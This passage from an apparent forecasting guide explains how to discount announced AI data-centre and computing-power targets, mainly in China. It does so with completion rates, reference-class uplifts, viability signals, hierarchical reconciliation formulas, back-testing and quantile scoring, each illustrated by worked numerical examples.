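In the central case, 47 per cent of the 50 GW of unbuilt capacity is built. TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) gives a similar proportion for the whole world, with more than 200 GW announced and more than 100 GW expected in five years. This supports the central case only weakly, because the forecast may include projects that no one has announced yet.

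These figures don't measure AI computing power, which Everlyn and colleagues plan to add later. Converting the example requires two more assumptions, AI's share of capacity and the power its chips need. If AI chips use 20 per cent of existing capacity and 60 per cent of the additions, they use 4.8 + 14.1 = 18.9 GW. At 1.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, the buildings could hold 12.6 million of them. Less efficient Chinese chips might need 3 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, which would cut the number to 6.3 million.

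China is unlikely to have that many chips. Officials counted 2,592 EFLOPS, or about 2.6 million H100-equivalents, at the end of September 2026. If the country obtains another million a year, which is a guess, it will have about 4.8 million at the end of 2028. K and the forecast are therefore both 4.8 million. The completion rates, which moved the power forecast by 20 GW, hardly affect this one. The buildings become the tighter limit, with room for 4.3 million, only if the low rates and the inefficient chips occur together.

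### Finding a completion rate

A completion rate is valid only for the kind of list it was calculated from. Sightline Climate, a data firm, counted about 5 GW under construction among the data centres due worldwide in 2026, and up to 11 GW with no sign of building work, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). News outlets turned Sightline's US figures into the claim that half of the year's capacity would be late or cancelled.

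Knuhtsen and colleagues, who work at SemiAnalysis, argue that Sightline's list consists mostly of large public announcements, many of them by inexperienced developers. By their count, the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 GW in the United States. SemiAnalysis leaves speculative projects out of its near-term forecast and places them in 2028 or later. Over six months, its forecast for the end of 2026 changed by about 1 per cent for the big cloud companies' own buildings and by less than 5 per cent for the ones they rent. SemiAnalysis sells that forecast, and a stable forecast can still be wrong. Even if it is wrong, a forecaster who took Sightline's 5 out of 16 GW as a completion rate and applied it to SemiAnalysis' shorter list would discount the same speculative projects twice.

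Projects with and without firm dates should be discounted at different rates, because those with dates are more likely to be under construction. Futurism reports that 29 per cent of the data centre capacity due in 2027 was under construction (6.3 of 21.5 GW), compared with 12 per cent of the capacity with no firm date (4.5 of 37 GW). These percentages do not measure how much capacity will be completed.

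Green hydrogen, which is made with renewable electricity, has some of the best-measured completion rates for announced projects. *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap*, by Odenweller and Ueckerdt, compares yearly versions of an international project database. The 2021 version listed 4.3 GW of capacity due to open in 2023, the 2022 version listed 2.6 GW and the 2023 version listed 1.0 GW. The capacity that opened was 0.3 GW, 7 per cent of the 2021 figure. The share that opened fell to 4 per cent in 2024, according to Chemistry World.

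Yearly copies of the project list matter because projects disappear from it. Of the capacity on the 2021 list, 14 per cent was missing from later copies and 86 per cent was late. A researcher with only the latest list would miss the dropped projects and overestimate the completion rate.

Almost nothing on the 2021 list opened on time, so the 0.3 GW that opened in 2023 came from projects that joined the schedule later. The 7 per cent is therefore a ratio of totals. It suits forecasts of the national figure, which includes those later projects. The on-time rate for the listed projects, which was close to zero, is a better guide to whether a particular project will open on time.

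A completion rate also needs a deadline. US developers expected to add 6.7 GW of battery storage in the second quarter of 2026, and about 73 per cent of the planned projects came online in that quarter, S&P Global reported. A few large sites that were due soon afterwards accounted for most of the rest. The completion rate was about 73 per cent by the end of June and may be close to 100 per cent by December.

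### Borrowing a record from similar projects

A county building its first computing centre has no track record, so reference-class forecasting uses the results of similar projects elsewhere. Oxford Global Projects' *Reference Class Forecast* (2020) describes the method in three steps: find a class of similar finished projects, work out the spread of their results, and place the new project within that spread. *From Nobel Prize to project management*, a paper for project managers by the Danish planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg, sets out the theory and first practical use of the method. According to the paper, planners misjudge a project because they concentrate on its details, the "inside view", when the results of similar projects are a better guide.

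Britain's transport department has used the method since 2004 and publishes "uplifts", the percentages that planners should add to their estimates. The consultancy Oxford Global Projects revised them in 2020 in *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals*. The table measures overruns from the final business case, the last approval before construction. The columns headed "80th percentile" show the overrun that 80 per cent of projects did not exceed.

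| Class | Cost: mean | Cost: median | Cost: 80th percentile | Delay: mean | Delay: median | Delay: 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 30% | 19% | 60% | 28% | 20% | 61% |
| Buildings | 44% | 13% | 84% | 32% | 5% | 68% |
| IT systems | 42% | 0% | 50% | 28% | 0% | 58% |

The typical IT project came in on budget, but a minority went so far over that the average overrun was 42 per cent. A forecaster adding up many projects should use the mean, because the total includes those few large overruns. The median suits a forecast for a single typical project.

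Progress through planning made very large cost overruns less likely but did not reduce the typical overrun. For rail, the 80th percentile of overruns fell from 121 per cent at the earliest business case to 60 per cent at the final one, but the median stayed at 19 per cent throughout.

A forecaster can turn the delays into a completion rate. Suppose a city approves a data centre that should take 24 months. If its delays follow the pattern for the class of buildings, it has a 50 per cent chance of opening within about 25 months and an 80 per cent chance within about 40. These chances assume that the project is eventually finished, because researchers can measure overruns only on finished projects. The forecaster therefore has to multiply them by a separate estimate of the chance that the project is not abandoned.

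Cost overruns reduce the computing power a centre can buy when its budget is fixed. Suppose a county has 300 million yuan and plans to spend 90 million on the building and power supply and 210 million on chips. The average uplift of 44 per cent adds about 40 million to the cost of the building and power supply. It doesn't apply to the chips, because suppliers quote a price for them. That leaves 170 million for chips, enough for 81 per cent of the planned computing power.

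Two warnings about the British figures also apply to AI. Oxford Global Projects considers a class of fewer than 20 projects too small. It also says planners should add the uplift to a basic estimate with no allowance for risk, because otherwise they count the same risk twice.

### When the classes disagree

Chinese wind and solar builders added about 1.8 times the capacity that the provinces had planned for 2021 to 2025, while the Hongxin chip factory in Wuhan never made a chip. A forecaster who thinks an AI project is equally likely to go either way would average 1.8 and 0 to get 0.9. That looks like a confident forecast that the project will nearly meet its target, which neither case supports. It would be more honest to forecast the two outcomes separately and give a probability for each.

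Splitting the project into parts can often give a better estimate. A computing centre's building and cooling equipment resemble a solar farm, because crews repeat a standard design with parts that anyone can buy. Odenweller and Ueckerdt cite research that found high failure rates in complex, customised technologies such as carbon capture, but not in modular ones such as solar panels and wind turbines. Hydrogen plants fall in between, because factories mass-produce the central component but engineers must design much of the rest for each site.

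For a county, advanced chips belong in the same reference class as Hongxin, because money alone cannot buy them in quantity. A forecaster can therefore apply the completion rate of other Chinese data centres to the building, but should count the chips under the national ceiling instead of giving them their own rate. A plan to train a leading model needs a third reference class, made up of companies that have tried to train one. Most of those in China had stopped by 2025.

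The reference class should match the AI plans in what caused past results as well as in the type of equipment. Provinces beat their solar targets while panel prices were collapsing, so the solar record is a fair guide to AI only if the price of AI's scarce inputs also falls. Some state plans turn out too low for other reasons. China's grid companies spent 24 per cent more in 2021 to 2025 than they planned, according to Everlyn and colleagues, so pᵢ can be greater than 1.

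Famous projects make a poor reference class, because people remember BYD and Hongxin and forget the ordinary ones. A fair class contains every project that met the description at the start, whatever its outcome. The method also works less well against deliberate exaggeration than against honest optimism, because officials who know that the central government will halve their figures can double them.

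### Signals that deserve more weight

Paid-in capital, delivered chips, connected power and signed tenants are all better evidence than an announcement. Each rules out a particular kind of failure. Checking paid-in capital would have exposed Hongxin, and checking for signed tenants would have separated the busy centres of 2024 from the empty ones.

A signal is useful to the extent that it is more common among projects that succeed than among those that fail. Suppose a forecaster has records of 200 announced centres, of which 50 opened. Of those 50, 30 had signed a tenant in advance, while only 15 of the 150 failures had. Then 30 of the 45 centres with a tenant opened (67 per cent), compared with 20 of the 155 without one (13 per cent) and 25 per cent of all centres. If the mayor had praised 90 per cent of the successes and 90 per cent of the failures, the praise would not help predict which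 centres open.

The lowest signal also limits how much computing power a centre can run. A centre with all of its power, 60 per cent of its money and 40 per cent of its chips can run at most 40 per cent of its planned computing power. Averaging the three figures would give 67 per cent, which the centre cannot reach until more chips arrive.

Even projects that show strong signs of going ahead are often cancelled or delayed. The American Public Power Association reports that developers of US power plants withdraw more than 40 per cent of capacity after they have signed a grid agreement. Of the hydrogen capacity that had a final investment decision or was under construction in the 2022 list, only 8 per cent opened on schedule in 2023.

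Knuhtsen and colleagues consider a US data centre past its riskiest phase once the developer has at least two, and preferably three, of land, a power supply and permits. They also look for orders of equipment with long delivery times, because these orders require a deposit. The developer's experience matters too. DataOne, which had no earlier US data centre, planned to deliver the first 50 MW of a New Jersey site in four months and 100 MW by the end of 2025. Satellite images in mid-December showed cooling equipment for only about 25 MW. The first 50 MW took ten or eleven months, which is still fast for the industry.

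### Reconciling the regions with the nation

After the first six steps, the regional total will still differ from national estimates based on other evidence. Reconciliation adjusts both the regional and national figures until the regions add up to the national total, and it changes the less certain figures most. Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman introduced the standard method in *Optimal forecast reconciliation for hierarchical and grouped time series through trace minimization* (2019) and tested it on simulated data and Australian tourism data.

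In an invented country with two regions, analysts estimate that the nation will have 8 units of capacity, with a variance of 1. Variance is the square of the typical error, so a larger variance means a less certain figure. The regional forecasts are 6 and 5, each with a variance of 2. Their sum, 11, is 3 more than the national estimate. If the errors are independent, this gap of 3 has a variance of 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. Each figure then moves by its own variance times 3/5. The national estimate rises by 0.6 to 8.6, and the regional forecasts each fall by 1.2, to 4.8 and 3.8, which also add up to 8.6.

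For any number of regions and levels, the formula is

ỹ = S(S′W⁻¹S)⁻¹S′W⁻¹ŷ,

where ŷ is the list of original forecasts and ỹ the list of reconciled ones. S is a table of ones and zeros that records which regions add up to which totals, and W contains the variances of the original errors and their covariances, which measure how far the errors move together. The symbol ′ turns a table on its side, and ⁻¹ stands for its inverse.

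Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved in *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* that each region's reconciled figure is a weighted average of its own forecast and the forecasts implied by the totals. This version is easier to explain to a provincial official. Region A forecast 6, with a variance of 2. Subtracting region B's forecast from the national estimate gives an implied forecast for A of 8 − 5 = 3, with a variance of 1 + 2 = 3. Weighting each forecast by the inverse of its variance gives (6 × 3 + 3 × 2) ÷ 5 = 4.8, the same as before.

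The method is valid only if the original forecasts are unbiased, meaning right on average. *Learning Optimal Projection for Forecast Reconciliation* notes that reconciled forecasts are unbiased if the initial ones are. Regional AI targets are usually biased. Suppose the two regions' past forecasts were 1.5 times too high. Dividing the current forecasts by 1.5 gives 4 and 3.33, a total of 7.33, which is now below the national estimate. The variances fall to 0.89 each, because dividing a figure by 1.5 divides its variance by 2.25. Reconciliation then gives about 4.21 and 3.55 for the regions and 7.8 for the nation. Without the correction, the national figure was 8.6, so the bias raised the national estimate when the corrected regional forecasts would have lowered it.

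Regions can also share errors, and a forecaster who treats those errors as independent gives the regional total too much weight. If the two regional errors in the original example have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their sum is 6 instead of 4, and the national figure becomes 8.43, closer to the independent estimate.

Forecasters usually estimate W from past errors. Chinese AI targets have had too few past rounds for that, so the variances are judgements, and it makes sense to try several values. Giving large and small regions equal variances can make the small region's forecast negative. If the two regions had forecast 10 and 1, the method would have reduced them to 8.8 and −0.2. Dividing the same total variance in proportion to size gives 7.8 and 0.8.

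The national estimate also has to rest on different evidence from the regional total. If an analyst derives it from chip supply and the forecaster has already capped the regional total at the same chip supply, the two figures will agree closely because both come from the same supply estimate. The reconciled figure will then look more certain than it is. In that case it is better to skip step 7 or use a national estimate with another basis, such as company spending.

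### When a regional plan deserves more weight than a national target

Reconciliation gives a regional plan more weight when its variance is smaller. If the two regions' variances were 1 instead of 2, the reconciled total would be 9, with regions of 5 and 4.

A regional plan deserves more weight if it names sites and budgets, uses a unit that everyone measures the same way, and comes from a government that usually hits its targets. Guizhou's computing target, which the province had almost met by July 2026, is a good example. Regional plans also deserve more weight when the central government has reason to set a number it is sure to reach, as it did with its 2030 wind and solar goal. Such a goal is biased downwards, and shrinking the regional figures towards it would repeat the bias, so the forecaster should correct the goal first or leave it out.

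National evidence deserves more weight when provinces share a scarce input such as chips. Provincial officials can know their own land, budget and customers well without knowing how many chips the other 30 provinces will buy. The weights can therefore differ within one plan. For example, a forecaster can rely on Guizhou's officials for when their buildings will be ready, but should rely more on national evidence for how many chips China will make in 2028.

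### Common mistakes

A flat discount for all regions gives the right total only by chance. Suppose two regions each announce 100 units, and one usually delivers 90 per cent of what it announces and the other 20 per cent. A flat rate of 55 per cent gives the correct total of 110. If the less reliable region then announces 200, the flat rate gives 165 instead of 130. The error grows as that region announces more. Measured delivery rates differ this much between places. In the hydrogen data for 2023, Asian projects did better than the global average, European ones did worse, and no Australian capacity opened on time.

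Discounting twice is harder to notice, because each discount looks reasonable by itself. A completion rate from past Texas requests already allows for duplicates, so the forecaster should not also remove them from the new list. If past centres failed because they could not get chips, their completion rate already reflects the shortage, and applying the cap counts it twice. In the pipeline example, Everlyn and colleagues may have kept doubtful projects out of the dated group. If so, 95 per cent might be a better completion rate for that group than 80, and the forecast would be 50.5 GW.

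A simple check is to write next to each factor the cause of failure it covers. If a cause appears twice, one of the factors has to change.

Completion rates also become outdated. According to Rand and colleagues, the typical time from grid request to opening for US power plants rose from 22 months for those that opened in 2008 to 36 months in 2015 and 55 months in 2024. A three-year completion rate from the 2000s would therefore be too high today, even if developers abandoned projects no more often than they did then. Withdrawals can fall quickly too. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) reports that developers withdrew 733 GW of proposed power plants in all of 2025 but 245 GW in the first half of 2026.

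Conditions for data centres have changed within a year. Olivia Wang of Sightline told Latitude Media that developers had planned the 2025 projects before the present shortages of labour and equipment, and still struggled to finish on time. Local opposition has also grown, delaying or stopping at least 75 US projects worth more than $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. That matched the scale of opposition in all of 2025, according to the research firm Data Center Watch, cited in Fortune (2026). Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that opposition mostly stops projects that exist only on paper and adds months to funded ones. If they are right, a forecaster should cut the rate for announced projects and lengthen the delay for funded ones.

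Test results, the size of the largest clusters and the laboratories' track records are much better evidence of the quality of a country's AI models than a discounted target is. The revenue in a corrected forecast may still come largely from cameras and memory chips, and a corrected computing forecast does not show how many chips are in one place or what researchers will do with them.

### Testing on past years

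A fair back-test uses only what a forecaster could have known at the time. The yearly copies of the hydrogen database allow this. A forecaster can start a similar archive for AI by saving each province's plan on the day it comes out, because later versions overwrite earlier ones. Guangdong's first plan had a target of more than 150 billion yuan for its core AI industry in 2025, Asia Times reported, but in 2024 the government raised that target to 300 billion. The province then reported more than 300 billion. Guangdong looks accurate if the test uses the 2024 target but far too cautious if it uses the first one.

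Local AI plans for 2020, the first round of targets, added up to 429 billion yuan by Nesta's count. CAICT later estimated the industry at 303 billion, which suggests multiplying regional totals by 0.71. Applying this factor to the 704 billion yuan that eight provinces had planned for 2025 gives 497 billion, but the ministry reported more than 1,200 billion. The undiscounted sum was already 41 per cent too low, and the discount made it 59 per cent too low. Missing provinces and a wider definition explain part of the gap, and such differences are a reason not to carry a single factor from one round to the next.

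The forecaster has to choose the outcome series before running the test. The industry ministry's and CAICT's figures for the core industry in 2019 differ about fivefold, and a forecaster who chooses between them afterwards can make almost any method look good.

### Scoring the forecast

Percentage errors understate how far off low forecasts are, because a forecast can be too high by any percentage but never more than 100 per cent too low. For 2020 the provincial sum was 1.4 times the outcome, while the outcome was twice the national target. As percentages these errors look similar, at 42 per cent too high and 50 per cent too low. The logarithm of the ratio of forecast to outcome treats both directions alike. Its absolute value is 0.35 for the provincial sum and 0.70 for the national target, so by this measure the target was twice as far off.

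Forecasters should score a range as well as the central figure. One common measure is the quantile score. The forecaster names a figure that the outcome should fall below with probability q. The penalty is q times the difference if the outcome is above that figure, and (1 − q) times the difference if it is below.

Suppose a forecaster of the Chinese pipeline gives 38 GW as the 10th percentile, 47.5 GW as the median and 58 GW as the 90th percentile, and that 44 GW is in place at the end of 2028. The penalties are 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, 0.5 × 3.5 = 1.75 and 0.1 × 14 = 1.4, a total of 3.75. Someone who gave the naive sum of 74 GW for all three percentiles would have a total penalty of 27 + 15 + 3 = 45. This scoring penalises both overconfidence and ranges too wide to be useful.

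The naive sum is easy to beat, so the forecast should also be compared with a simple rule, such as assuming that last year's growth continues. If the forecast is no more accurate than that rule over several years, the extra work has added nothing.

Scoring each step separately shows whether an accurate total was luck. In the central case, 16 GW of dated and 7.5 GW of announced capacity arrive. If 12 GW and 11.5 GW arrive instead, the total is still 47.5 GW, but the correct rates were 60 per cent for dated and 38 per cent for announced capacity. The next forecast will be wrong if it reuses the central-case rates and the mix of projects changes. The scores for the 31 provinces are also not independent tests, since one chip shortage or price collapse affects them all in the same year.

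The forecaster should score the total on the original date and again two years later, using the same list. If capacity that was missing in 2028 is present in 2030, the next forecast should use a longer delay. If it is still missing, the next forecast should use a lower completion rate.
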